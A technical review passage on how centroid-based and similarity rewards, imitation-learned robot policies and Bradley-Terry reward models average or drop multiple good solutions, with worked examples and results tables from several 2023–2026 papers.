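None of these steps requires the correct answer. The method assumes that correct solutions end in nearly the same hidden state and that incorrect ones end in many different states.

To check this, the researchers generated 1,000 answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and had GPT-4o grade them. The 913 correct answers had a mean distance of 0.249 from the center, and the 34 incorrect ones had a mean distance of 1.029. The other 53 presumably received intermediate grades. The gap is large, but because 91% of the answers were correct, the center would almost inevitably be near them. These results do not show that the method would find the correct answers if most answers were wrong.

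Math problems suit the method well. Two solutions may use different steps but end in the same number, so a hidden state taken at the very end may have lost most of the difference between them.

The next test compared ways of finding the center. Each percentage is the accuracy on GSM8K after training, for three sizes of the Qwen3 model:

| How the method scores answers | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
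| Distance to the plain mean | 57.12% | 68.45% | 77.89% |
| K-means, two clusters | 58.85% | 70.12% | 79.23% |
| Eigenvector centrality | 59.43% | 71.56% | 80.56% |
| Distance to the reweighted center | 61.25% | 73.88% | 82.34% |

The reweighted center beat the plain mean by 4 to 5 points. K-means sorts the answers into two clusters, treats one as good and the other as bad, and rewards closeness to the good one, so it does not test several prototypes. None of the four methods rewards two separate groups of good answers.

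Latent-GRPO also beat a rule-based reward that checked answers against the key, by 2 to 3 points on GSM8K. Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute this to its graded scores, since the rule gives only 0 or 1. The comparison calls for some caution because on MATH, a set of harder problems, the rule-based reward left the 1.7B model at 42.1%, below the 55.6% of the smaller 0.6B model, which suggests that something went wrong in that run.

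Results on tests outside the training data were mixed for the smaller models. The 0.6B model fell from 77.6% to 67.3% on MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, and its average over five tests fell from 39.5% to 37.2%. Training with GPT-4o as judge lowered that average further, to 36.0%. The 1.7B model lost 1 to 4 points on each of the three mathematics tests but gained on the two general ones. The 4B model improved on all five tests.

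### Eight answers in two equally good clusters

Zhang, Ma and colleagues list open-ended generation among the uses they have not yet explored. The five steps are simple enough to work through by hand. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, applies them to eight open-ended answers that fall into two equally good clusters, A and B, with the embeddings in A perpendicular to those in B.

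With four answers in each cluster, the first center lies halfway between the clusters, at a distance of 0.77 from every answer. All the weights are equal, so the center doesn't move. Every answer gets the same score, so the reward provides no training signal.

With five answers in A and three in B, the first center is closer to A, at a distance of 0.53, than to B, at 0.99. Since σ is 0.22, each answer in A then gets about 1,300 times the weight of an answer in B, and the center moves almost onto A. After five rounds it is 3° from A, with a distance of 0.06 to A and 1.37 to B. The rescaling turns these distances into a reward of 1 for every answer in A and 0 for every answer in B. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +0.77 for A and −1.29 for B. Training therefore makes the three good answers in B less likely, exactly as if they were wrong.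 The same would happen with a plain mean and no reweighting, because there are only two distinct distances and the rescaling turns them into 1 and 0.

Two variations show how sensitive the scores are:

| The eight answers | Final center | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in A, 4 in B | Halfway | Same as B | Same as A |
| 5 in A, 3 in B | 3° from A | 1 | 0 |
| 4 in A, 4 in B, with one A answer tilted 1° toward B | 6° from A | 0.99 to 1 | 0 |
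| 4 in A, 3 in B, 1 blend halfway between | 1° from the blend | 0.03 | 0 |

In the third row, a tilt of a single degree breaks the tie. The eight distances are almost equal, so σ is tiny, and the tilted answer, which is slightly closer to the center than the others, takes practically all the weight in the first round. Real answers never coincide exactly, so an even split would usually end with one cluster winning more or less by chance. (This assumes exact arithmetic. A program that computed the weights as written could round them all to zero.)

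The last row shows a clear averaging failure. The blended answer gets a reward of 1, and the seven good answers get almost nothing. But nobody has measured, for these hidden states, whether a real blend of two texts would have an embedding halfway between them.

The larger cluster's advantage can also grow during training, because each update makes that cluster larger in the next group. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this effect in a related method that rewards answers for agreeing with a majority vote. If the most popular answer is wrong, training still rewards it, and its share of the vote grows. In the example with two good clusters, the larger cluster's answers are good, but the other good answers disappear in the same way.

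*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewards closeness to a center even though the items are supposed to differ, and offsets this with a term that rewards difference. Its model writes both solutions to science questions and strategies for checking them, such as testing a formula at extreme values or working backward from the result. Part of a strategy's reward rises with its closeness to the average embedding, on the assumption that strategies near the center are less likely to be off topic. Another part rises with the angle between the strategy and the others, measured from the center. For five strategies of one kind and three of another, with perpendicular embeddings, closeness gives 0.40 to the majority and 0 to the minority, while the angle term gives 0.86 and 1.43. With both terms weighted by one half, the minority comes out slightly ahead, at 0.71 against 0.63. The reward also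 includes how well a strategy separates widely accepted solutions from the rest, which matters because an irrelevant strategy could also earn a high angle score.

### Hidden-Align and verified answers

In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) pull the hidden states of answers toward one another only after a program has confirmed that the answers are correct. Their method, Hidden-Align, does this with a small extra term in the training loss, weighted at 0.001. The reward remains 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so if all eight answers in the five-to-three example passed the check, all eight would get the same reward.

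Wang and colleagues first measured how similar the hidden states of correct solutions are at different points in the text. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was about 0.4 during the reasoning, 0.84 just before the marker that introduces the final answer, and above 0.9 within the answer. How much of the difference between solutions the embedding removes therefore depends on where it is taken. They took it just before the marker, where the hidden states have largely converged but still reflect some of the differences in reasoning.

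With this addition, average accuracy over eight mathematics tests rose from 37.4% to 41.2% for a 1.7B model, from 52.0% to 58.2% for a 4B model, and from 60.3% to 65.7% for a 14B model. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Further comparisons with the 4B model, averaged over four of the tests, help to separate the possible causes:

| Addition to DAPO | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
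| Pull correct answers together | 49.7% |
| Pull all answers together, correct or not | 42.6% |
| Push all answers apart | 45.3% |
| Pull correct answers together at the last token | 41.0% |

Pulling all the answers together, which is closer to what Latent-GRPO rewards, helped very little. Most of the improvement came from checking correctness first. But pushing all the answers apart also beat the baseline, so convergence cannot be the only thing that helps.

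The last row is relevant to Latent-GRPO, which takes its embeddings from the last token. Wang and colleagues found that pairs of correct answers were not clearly more similar there than pairs that included a wrong one, and they attribute the clustering at that token to formatting. The two teams used different problems and measures, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the last token seems to be a less reliable indicator of correctness than the distances of 0.249 and 1.029 suggest.

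Wang and colleagues argue that Hidden-Align does not reduce the variety of solutions, because the different routes appear in the text before the point where the loss applies. They also report that the model more often finds at least one correct answer in several attempts. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since a model can solve more problems while using fewer methods. They tested only mathematics problems with a single final answer, so all correct solutions to a problem ended in the same place.

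### One reference answer as the center

Open-ended tasks have no final answer to check, so reward functions often measure similarity to a reference text instead. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) scores a character's reply partly by BERTScore, which matches each token to the most similar token in the reference. *EAPO* (2026) scores answers to open-ended questions by a combination of their word overlap with a reference answer, a relevance score from a second network, and a language model's judgment of the reasoning. Scores based on word overlap or embedding similarity are easy to compute, but they agree poorly with human preferences when the answers are long, according to *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025).

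With one reference per prompt, the center is itself a good answer, so the reward peaks where it should, but other good answers score lower. If the reference for a metaphor about time is "time is a river", then "time is a weaver" loses points for being different.

Averaging can return over a whole training set. The model writes without access to the reference and often trains on each prompt only once, so it can learn which kind of answer scores well on average across similar prompts. Suppose half the references for these prompts are of one kind and half are of another, with perpendicular embeddings. By the earlier calculation for cosine similarity, an answer halfway between the two kinds scores 0.71, while an answer that matches one kind averages 0.5.

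A threshold can prevent this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a Qwen3 model on Tibetan–Chinese translation and on writing Tibetan headlines. Their reward gives nothing for a cosine similarity s up to a threshold τ, and above it gives

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

The threshold τ is set near the model's average similarity before reinforcement learning, which was 0.56 in translation. With τ = 0.56, the halfway answer gets (0.71 − 0.56)/0.44, or about 0.33. An answer that matches one kind still gets 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5, so committing to one kind now gets a higher average reward. But if the two kinds are only 60° apart, the halfway answer has a similarity of 0.87 to both and gets 0.70, which is again higher than 0.5. For this τ, the threshold helps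 only when the two kinds are more than roughly 77° apart.

In the experiments, the similarity reward did better on headline writing, the more open task, than on translation. GPT-5.2 compared the outputs of a model trained on this reward with those of a model trained to imitate the references. On translation, it preferred the imitating model in 59.2% of cases and the rewarded model in 33.5%. On headlines, it preferred the rewarded model, by 51.2% to 35.1%. A headline can take many forms and a single reference covers only one, but imitation ties the model to the exact words of that reference, so the similarity reward was the looser of the two. The result gives little evidence of how the similarity reward would compare with one that accepted several different headlines.

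Zhang, Liu and colleagues also replaced the embedding-similarity reward with BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Translations then had an average embedding similarity of 0.64 to the references, compared with 0.72 for the embedding reward. This comparison favors the embedding reward because that reward directly optimizes the similarity being measured.

### Rewarding only what good solutions share

One response to all these problems is to score only the features that every good solution has, as a reward based on |x| does for the obstacle.

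Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to mathematics in *ConsensusBench*. They argue that scoring steps against a single solution penalizes valid reasoning that takes another path. They collected correct solutions from five language models and dropped any problem with fewer than three correct solutions. GPT-5.2 then extracted the intermediate conclusions, such as an equation or value, that appeared consistently across the solutions. The dataset has 5,577 problems, with an average of 6.8 shared conclusions each. During training, a program looks for these conclusions in the model's text, and the fraction it finds, called coverage, adds to the reward for the final answer.

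This avoids a center altogether. Two solutions can look completely different and both get full marks, provided that they pass through the same conclusions. But "frequently reached" is weaker than "necessary". Suppose that a problem has five listed conclusions and that a valid but unusual proof reaches only two of them, so its coverage is 0.4. What this costs depends on how the developers combine coverage with correctness, and Yan and colleagues tried three ways:

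| Reward | Correct, usual route | Correct, unusual route | Incorrect, but reaches all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of correctness and coverage | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The higher of correctness and coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage first, correctness in a later stage | 1, then 1 | 0.4, then 1 | 1, then 0 |

Only the second reward never penalizes a correct solution for its route, and it can also give full marks to a wrong answer.

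All three outperformed a reward for correctness alone in most tests. With a 4B model and DAPO, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.4% to 60.6% with the average, 59.6% with the higher of the two and 66.6% with the two-stage version. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, the number of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 8 to 10 with the average and to 12 with each of the other two. But with GRPO instead of DAPO, the two-stage version lowered the same model's GSM8K score from 92.1% to 83.0%. None of these tests measured how many different methods the trained models used, so they do not show whether unusual ones survived.

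Yan and colleagues tested how well coverage distinguished correct from incorrect solutions for each of four models, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The lowest score was 63.0, for DeepSeek-V4-pro, which had no part in building the dataset. This is a weak sign that the dataset is missing routes, though the score for GPT-5.2, which helped build it, was close at 65.5.

Mathematics is a favorable case because correct solutions to one problem have a lot in common. Two good openings for a ghost story may share little beyond a ghost and correct grammar, which a dull opening also has. Shared features can also fail to rule out a blend of good answers. In the Wi-Fi router example, both kinds of good answer and the answer that mixes them are polite and deal with the customer's router.

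## What robot policies do with several good actions

Robot control offers the clearest physical examples of averaging, but many of them involve no reward. In those, the robot copies demonstrations, and it averages them because of the form of its policy and the way developers train it. A policy learned from a reward more often settles on one good action and neglects the others.

### Why a single predicted action becomes an average

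Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took at each recorded observation. If the policy outputs exactly one action per observation, but people acted differently from the same spot, the averaging identity implies that squared error is lowest when the policy outputs the mean of their actions. In the obstacle example, that mean is 0, which leads to a collision.

A policy that outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions has the same problem. The best fit to the demonstrations has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the most likely action is a head-on collision, and 38% of samples hit the obstacle.

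When the demonstrations are evenly split, absolute error, like plain distance, is the same everywhere between the two good positions, so it does not keep the policy out of the middle. If 60% of the demonstrations go left, absolute error is lowest at −1, so the policy follows the majority. Squared error is lowest at −0.2, which is still inside the obstacle.

### Policies that output one path and policies that output many

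*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with known numbers of valid routes. Circle has two routes around obstacles, and Sequential has four, from two left-or-right choices in a row. Radial has 16 goals arranged around the start, with obstacles between neighboring directions. In Corridor, 16 gaps between obstacles lead to the same endpoint. Each task had 1,000 demonstrations. The policy received one image at the start, then output the whole 60-step path and could not correct it later. A path succeeded if it hit nothing, ended close to a valid endpoint and was at least 80% as long as the average demonstration.

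The researchers compared a deterministic policy, which always gives the same path for the same image, with several that use random numbers to produce different paths. Some of these draw a hidden code, called a latent variable, and decode it into a path. Others, the diffusion and flow policies, start from random noise in the shape of a path and transform it step by step into a usable one. These are the success rates, averaged over three training runs:

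| Policy | Circle (2 routes) | Sequential (4) | Corridor (16) | Radial (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent code, KL-regularized | 96% | 94% | 47% | 48% |
| Latent code from a fixed list | 57% | 67% | 52% | 52% |
| Latent code drawn by a flow model | 100% | 96% | 48% | 46% |
| Flow | 94% | 91% | 44% | 49% |
| Diffusion | 100% | 89% | 41% | 44% |

The deterministic policy never succeeded, and on every task its path ran between the valid ones. Datres and colleagues give absolute error, not squared error, as the standard loss for their latent-code policies, and they seem to have used it for the deterministic policy too. Absolute error doesn't prevent these in-between paths when the valid routes are evenly balanced.

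All but one of the other policies found at least 94% of the routes. The exception, which used a fixed list of codes, was unstable and failed completely in some runs. But even the policies that found nearly all the routes were unreliable. On the two tasks with 16 routes, about half of their paths were invalid.

### How a latent code loses the modes

A latent-code policy can also collapse to an average, depending on one training setting. During training, an encoder looks at the demonstrated path and compresses it into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the path from the code. When the robot runs on its own there is no demonstrated path to encode, so the policy draws a code at random from a simple distribution, the prior. To make these random codes usable, training adds a charge of β times the KL divergence between the encoder's codes and the prior. (The KL penalty in reinforcement learning compares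 a policy's outputs with those of a reference model. This one compares hidden codes.)

The KL penalty raises the loss when the code records which route the demonstrator took. Datres and colleagues prove that if the code identifies one of K equally common routes without error, the KL divergence is at least log K, or 0.69 for two routes and 2.77 for 16. If the penalty's weight β is large, the policy can lower its total loss by ignoring the code and predicting one compromise path.

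Their numbers for Circle show where this happens. In a run with β = 0.1, the reconstruction loss was 0.292 and the KL divergence was 0.667, for a total of 0.359. A policy that ignores the code pays nothing for KL but has a reconstruction loss of 0.459. Ignoring the code becomes cheaper once β exceeds (0.459 − 0.292) / 0.667, which is 0.25. For Sequential, the same calculation gives about 0.028. The measured success rates fit these estimates well:

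| β | Circle | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 76.6% | 91.8% |
| 0.01 | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.02 | not tested | 72.8% |
| 0.04 | not tested | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90.1% | 0% |
| 0.31 | 17.4% | not tested |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A very small β also causes problems, as the first row shows for Circle. The encoder's codes are then further from the prior, so a random code is more likely to be one the decoder never learned to handle. ACT, a popular imitation method for robot arms, uses β = 10 by default, and Datres and colleagues conclude that this probably produces policies with a single mode. But the thresholds for Circle and Sequential differ about ninefold, so finding the safe range for another task requires testing on that task.

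An alternative is to compare the prior with the codes of a whole batch of demonstrations together. The codes for different routes can then stay apart, as long as their combined distribution matches the prior. But at deployment, a code drawn at random from the prior may land in a gap between the routes' codes. With one such method, 72% of paths were valid when the code came from the encoder and 57% when it came from the prior.

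### Why diffusion and flow policies still produce some blends

Diffusion and flow policies have no such code, but they can still produce paths between the good ones. In the versions that Datres and colleagues analyze, the only randomness is the initial noise, and a small change in the noise makes a small change in the action. So some noise between the values that lead left and the values that lead right must lead into the obstacle.

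Suppose the robot facing the obstacle draws noise u from a standard Gaussian and takes the action Lu, cut off at −1 and +1. It collides whenever Lu is between −0.5 and +0.5, which happens 20% of the time with a slope L of 2 and 2% of the time with a slope of 20. A policy therefore needs a very steep transition to use both sides safely. Datres and colleagues prove more generally that the steepness of the map from noise to actions limits how many well-separated modes a policy can cover.

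One experiment on trained policies used pairs of noise samples that led to different routes and tested points on the straight line between them. In the Circle and Sequential tasks, almost every point gave a valid path. In the tasks with 16 routes, about half the points gave an invalid path, and the transitions between routes were less steep. These policies keep the separate modes but also produce some bad actions between them.

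### Averaging and dropping on a real robot

The same researchers gave a surgical robot the task of grasping a piece of bowel in a model abdomen without touching a sensitive spot, such as a tumor. There was a safe place to grasp on each side of the spot, and the 90 demonstrations were split evenly between the two. Each policy had 20 attempts:

| Policy | Successful grasps | Grasps of the sensitive spot | Sides used |
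|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0 | 20 | Neither |
| Flow | 19 | 1 | Both |
| Latent code, KL-regularized | 17 | 2 | Both |
| Latent code, batch-matched (Sinkhorn) | 17 | 2 | One |

The most useful comparison is between the first and last rows, where both policies lost the variety in the demonstrations. The deterministic policy averaged the two sides and grasped the forbidden spot every time, while the Sinkhorn policy used only one side and did as well as a policy that used both.

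Averaging seems to be much rarer in common robotics simulations. Datres and colleagues estimated that demonstrations in five standard benchmarks contain, on average, between 1.0 and 1.2 distinct actions for similar states. A deterministic policy did well on these benchmarks. On LIBERO, a collection of tasks with language instructions, it succeeded in 93.6% of trials, compared with 92.3% to 97.1% for the other policies. These averages could hide a few important points where several actions are good, because most states in a demonstration come after the choice. Once the arm has started toward one block, the next observation makes the choice clear, and a policy that replans every few steps can continue toward that block.

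A deterministic policy can look varied across many runs. In a task where the robot may push either of two blocks first, one such policy had an entropy of 0.98 bits over its completed sequences, close to the 1 bit that an even split between the two orders would give. The starting positions varied, so different starts could lead to different orders. Variety across runs is therefore weak evidence that a policy can act in more than one way in the same situation.

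### Why reinforcement learning drops modes instead

In behavioral cloning, every demonstration that the policy fails to match adds to the loss, so a policy that can output only one action has to output a compromise between the demonstrated ones. Reinforcement learning scores the policy's own actions, so the policy isn't penalized for good actions it never tries.

In the obstacle example, the single Gaussian policy that best fits the demonstrations (mean 0, standard deviation 1) has an expected reward of 0.79 under r₂, the reward with equal peaks at −1 and +1. A Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 gets 1.88. If training can adjust both the mean and the standard deviation, it can therefore increase the expected reward by moving the policy to one side and reducing the noise.

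A very noisy policy can do better centered between the good actions than on one of them. If developers fix the standard deviation at 1, a policy centered on +1 has an expected reward of about 0, so centering it on 0 is better. Noise smooths the policy's expected reward, just as wide bumps merged the two peaks in the smoothed reward earlier. For r₂, the best mean is 0 whenever the standard deviation is above about 0.8. Reinforcement learning usually ends with little noise, so it usually drops modes, but a policy that must stay very noisy can still average the good actions.

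Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, found that even diffusion policies that had learned several modes of behavior from demonstrations lost them when fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. One fine-tuning approach changes the diffusion model's weights. Another adds a small learned correction to its actions, and a third, steering, leaves the model unchanged and learns which noise to feed it.

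In their simplest task, a point moves from the center of a plane toward any of four goals, and the reward is one hand-written function with four equal peaks. For fine-tuning, the researchers rotated the goals by 22.5° or 45° from their positions in the demonstrations. Changing the policy's weights gave 100% success after both rotations, but on average the policy reliably reached only 2.3 of the four goals after the smaller rotation and 1.7 after the larger. Because the reward favored none of the goals, this loss of variety came from the optimization.

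Success rates alone would not have shown this, so Longhini and colleagues also counted how many modes the policy solved at least 80% of the time. They also measured the entropy of its choices, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attempts that use mode i. Entropy is zero if the policy always uses the same mode.

### Paying the policy to stay varied

To preserve the modes, Longhini and colleagues add a second reward. At the start of each attempt, the steering policy receives a random label z. A classifier q then tries to guess the label from the states that the robot visits, and the policy earns

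λ × (log q(z | state) − log p(z))

where p(z) is the label's probability before the attempt and λ sets the size of the bonus. With four equally likely labels, the part in parentheses is log 4, or 1.39, if the classifier is certain and right, and 0 if it can only guess. The policy earns more when different labels lead to visibly different behavior. Training starts with this bonus alone, so that the policy finds its modes before the task reward can narrow them down.

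The table shows the results of steering with and without the bonus. Each cell gives the success rate and the number of modes solved, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Steering alone | Steering with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a ball from either side of a bar | 98%, 2 of 2 | 100%, 2 of 2 |
| Lift a peg upright by either end | 78%, 0.7 of 2 | 88%, 1.7 of 2 |
| Move around obstacles to a finish line | 100%, 2 of 24 | 100%, 10 of 24 |
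| Walk to any of four goals (four-legged robot) | 100%, 1 of 4 | 97%, 3.7 of 4 |
| Do three of four kitchen jobs in any order | 99%, 1 of 24 | 82%, 2.3 of 24 |

The first task shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always drop modes. In the obstacle task, the policy had solved 20 of the 24 routes before fine-tuning, so it lost half of them even with the bonus. Longhini and colleagues suspect that the reward favors shorter routes. If so, part of the loss comes from the reward, unlike in the task with four equal peaks. On the walking task, they tried a standard entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in general, and the robot still went to only one goal.

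Gaining variety lowered the success rate much more in some tasks than in others. With the learned correction instead of steering, the peg-lifting policy went from one solved mode to two, while its success rate fell only from 100% to 99%. In the kitchen task, steering added about one solved sequence but lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points.

A bonus for variety also cannot preserve solutions that the policy never finds. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) trained sets of five or ten policies from scratch to be as different as possible while each stayed close to the best return. They measured diversity by averaging the features of the states each policy visits, then taking the squared distance from each policy's average to the nearest other average in the set. If x is the feature, one policy that passes on the left and one that passes on the right have a diversity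 of 4, and two that both pass on the left have 0. This measure also has an averaging problem, because a policy that alternates between the sides has the same average x as one that always crashes in the middle.

Domino, an existing method for learning diverse policies, produced little variety. When moving a rod through a field of posts, most of its policies took the safe routes around the edge. When pressing a button, all five policies in a training run often used the same part of the arm, although that part differed from run to run. Collision penalties separate the good solutions, so small random changes to a policy rarely lead from one solution to another.

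Braun and colleagues instead begin with an evolutionary search over whole movements, which can jump from one kind of solution to another, and then train the policies partly on the movements it finds. Across four tasks, including pushing and flipping a cube, this method gave 1.5 times the diversity of the best alternative at a similar return. They report returns rather than success rates, so the number of failed attempts is unclear. When they trained on the varied movements without also rewarding diversity, the policies became alike again.

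### When dropping a mode is the right choice

Some strategies work for the demonstrator but not for the robot. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025), every demonstration succeeded, yet policies became more reliable after the researchers removed some of the demonstrations. A person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, for example, but a robot's gripper may drop it. In a simulated two-arm task, some demonstrations put the arms where they could block the camera's view of the peg they were inserting.

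One method trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it, and records which attempts succeed. A small classifier learns to predict success from the robot's state. The method then scores each demonstration by its average predicted success and discards those below a threshold. On a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, this filtering raised the success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%, averaged over six mixtures of demonstrations. On four tasks with real robot arms, the gain was 15 to 40 percentage points. The filter tended to remove demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or gripped a marker by the edge of its cap.

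Some of this gain could come from reduced averaging, because with fewer strategies there is less to average. The experiments with real arms used ACT, which Datres and colleagues consider likely to collapse at its default setting. But the gain was also large on the square-nut task, which used a diffusion policy that can represent several strategies. Chen and colleagues also observed that the real robots reproduced distinct strategies, some of which mostly failed.

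A strategy can also fail because the robot saw too few examples of it. The filter would then discard a strategy that more demonstrations could have fixed, and the robot would have no alternative if its preferred strategy later became impossible. Still, the filter drops strategies based on evidence that they fail, whereas fine-tuning in the task with four equal goals dropped goals that were just as good as the ones it kept.

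### Telling a policy failure from a reward failure

None of these four papers trains a policy on a reward model learned from human judgments. The averaging results come from imitation, and the reinforcement learning results come from hand-written rewards, so neither is direct evidence that learned reward models give their highest reward to behavior that falls between good solutions.

The average of the demonstrated actions minimizes squared error, and it also scores highest under a reward that measures distance to the centroid. If developers rewarded the surgical robot for getting close to the average of the demonstrated grasp positions, the highest score would probably be at the sensitive spot, and a diffusion policy trained on that reward would learn to go there too.

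Developers can find out which part is at fault by scoring a few behaviors directly with the reward model. For the obstacle, these would be a pass on the left, a pass on the right and a collision. If the collision scores highest, the reward is wrong, and a more expressive policy will not help. If both passes score well above the collision and the robot still crashes, the problem is in the policy or its training. If the robot always goes left, equal scores for the two passes suggest that the optimizer is the cause, while a higher score for the left means that the robot is following the reward.

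## One reward fitted to people who disagree

When two groups want different things, a single Bradley-Terry reward trained on all their choices can favor a compromise that neither group wants. Contrary to a common claim, disagreement alone does not cause this. It happens only if the reward function is too simple for the data, or if enough people prefer the compromise to what the other group wants.

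### Two groups and three options

Suppose the robot can pass the obstacle on the left (A), pass on the right (B) or drive into the middle (C). Two equally large groups of people give these options the following utilities:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, pass on the left | 2 | 0 |
| B, pass on the right | 0 | 2 |
| C, hit the obstacle | −1 | −1 |

People choose between two options according to the Bradley-Terry model, using their own group's utilities. Group 1 prefers A to B 88% of the time and group 2 does so 12% of the time, so A wins half of the pooled comparisons. Against C, A wins 95% of the time in group 1 and 73% in group 2, or 84% overall. B also beats C 84% of the time overall.

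A reward model that can give each option its own score matches these numbers exactly by scoring A and B at 0 and C at −1.67. The compromise, C, scores lowest, so a policy trained on this reward would avoid the obstacle. More generally, Halpern and colleagues note that with enough data, such a model never ranks C above A if everybody prefers A to C, however much people disagree about B.

### A compromise that people can live with

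Now put a narrow gate in the middle of the obstacle, and let C be a slow trip through it, with utility c for both groups. C beats A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2 − c)) in group 1 and 1 / (1 + exp(−c)) in group 2. The average of the two is above one half exactly when c is above 1:

| Utility of the gate, c | How often C beats A | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | A and B |
| 1 | 50% | All three tie |
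| 1.5 | 60% | C |

At c = 1.5, people still choose their own favorite side over the gate 62% of the time, but they choose the gate over the other group's side 82% of the time, which matters more. This result is reasonable because the gate gives everyone a utility of 1.5, while either side gives an average of 1.

With a third group, a compromise can win even though it is worse on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equal groups who compare summaries. The first gets a utility of 4 from long summaries, 1 from medium ones and 0 from short ones. The second has the reverse preference, and the third gets 1 from medium summaries and 0 from the others. Medium summaries have a lower average utility than long or short ones (1 against 1.33), yet the pooled reward ranks them first. The margin is tiny, because medium summaries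 win only 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative. A policy that only maximized the reward would always write medium summaries, but one with a KL penalty would barely change its behavior for so small a difference.

A simulation in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) also supports the claim about unwanted compromises. It included one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, and a model trained on their pooled choices produced lukewarm coffee. Iced coffee is at −2.5 on the simulation's temperature scale and hot coffee is at +2.5. If each drinker's favorite has a utility of 0, the hot-coffee drinker's utility is −3.1 for coffee halfway between the two and −12.5 for iced coffee. The iced-coffee drinker is pickier, with a utility of −50 for the halfway temperature and −200 for hot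 coffee. Neither enjoys lukewarm coffee, but both strongly prefer it to the other's favorite. When a single simulated person liked both iced and hot coffee, the model learned two separate peaks.

Dumoulin and colleagues found a similar pattern with text. One simulated annotator liked sentences of up to 20 tokens and another liked sentences of 30 to 50. A language model trained on their mixed choices often wrote sentences of medium length, while one trained on a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences learned to write both. This is good evidence that pooling annotators' choices makes a difference, but weaker evidence that medium sentences had the highest reward. Averaged over the two annotators, medium sentences beat long ones 57% of the time but lost to short ones 60% of the time. They also compared the number of medium sentences with the number from models trained only on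 short or only on long text, which would rarely write any.

### What happens when the reward can have only one peak

The results so far assume that the model can score each option freely. If it cannot, it may be unable to match the pooled choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training then finds the closest fit the model allows, meaning the one with the smallest average KL divergence between actual and predicted choice probabilities. The average gives more weight to pairs that people compared more often.

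Go back to the solid obstacle, with A at x = −1, B at x = +1 and C at x = 0. The following table shows how the best fit changes with the form of the reward and with the data, when people compare every listed pair equally often:

| Form of the reward | Data | Score of C, the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Free score for each option | Comparisons of A, B and C | 1.67 below A and B |
| One quadratic peak | Comparisons of A, B and C | Equal to A and B |
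| One narrow bump | Comparisons of A, B and C | Equal to one side, 0.71 below the other |
| One quadratic peak | The same, plus a ditch on each side at x = −3 and x = +3 | 0.10 above A and B |
| Negative squared distance to the centroid | Demonstrations of A and B only | 1 above A and B |

The quadratic peak in the second row has the form r(x) = −k(x − m)², where m is the position of the peak and k, which cannot be negative, sets its steepness. The advantage of A over C is −k(1 + 2m), and that of B over C is −k(1 − 2m). They add up to −2k, which is never positive, but matching the data would require each to be +1.67. Moving the peak to raise one advantage lowers the other by at least as much. The best fit is therefore k = 0, which gives every option the same score. The same reasoning applies to any concave reward, meaning one whose graph never bends upward.

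A narrow bump also has a single peak, but it isn't concave, so it can fit better than a flat reward. Centered on A, it gives A a score of 0.71 and leaves B and C at 0. It fits equally well centered on B, so which group's favorite gets the same score as a collision depends on chance.

Adding the ditches in the fourth row brings back the averaging failure, although both groups rank the collision below A and B. Suppose everyone gives each ditch a utility of −1, the same as the collision. Since the ditches are far from the center, a small k is enough to explain why people avoid them. The best fit has k of about 0.10 and peaks at x = 0. It predicts that people choose the collision over A 53% of the time, but they actually do so 16% of the time. The better fit on comparisons involving ditches outweighs this error.

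This is an example of a more general problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The quadratic peak is such a reward, with features x and x². The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the fitted reward can violate a unanimous preference when other comparisons affect the total loss more.

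The prototype in the last row fails for a different reason. Demonstrations of A and B contain no evidence against C, so a reward based on closeness to their average ranks the collision highest. Comparisons can also lack this evidence. If people compare only A with B, a quadratic peak at the center fits the 50–50 result perfectly for every value of k, so the data cannot rule it out.

### Ranking by average win rate

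When each option can be given any score independently of the others, Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices ranks the options by their Borda count, the average rate at which they beat the alternatives. In the collision example, A wins 50% of the time against B and 84% against C, so it averages 67%. B also averages 67%, and C averages 16%.

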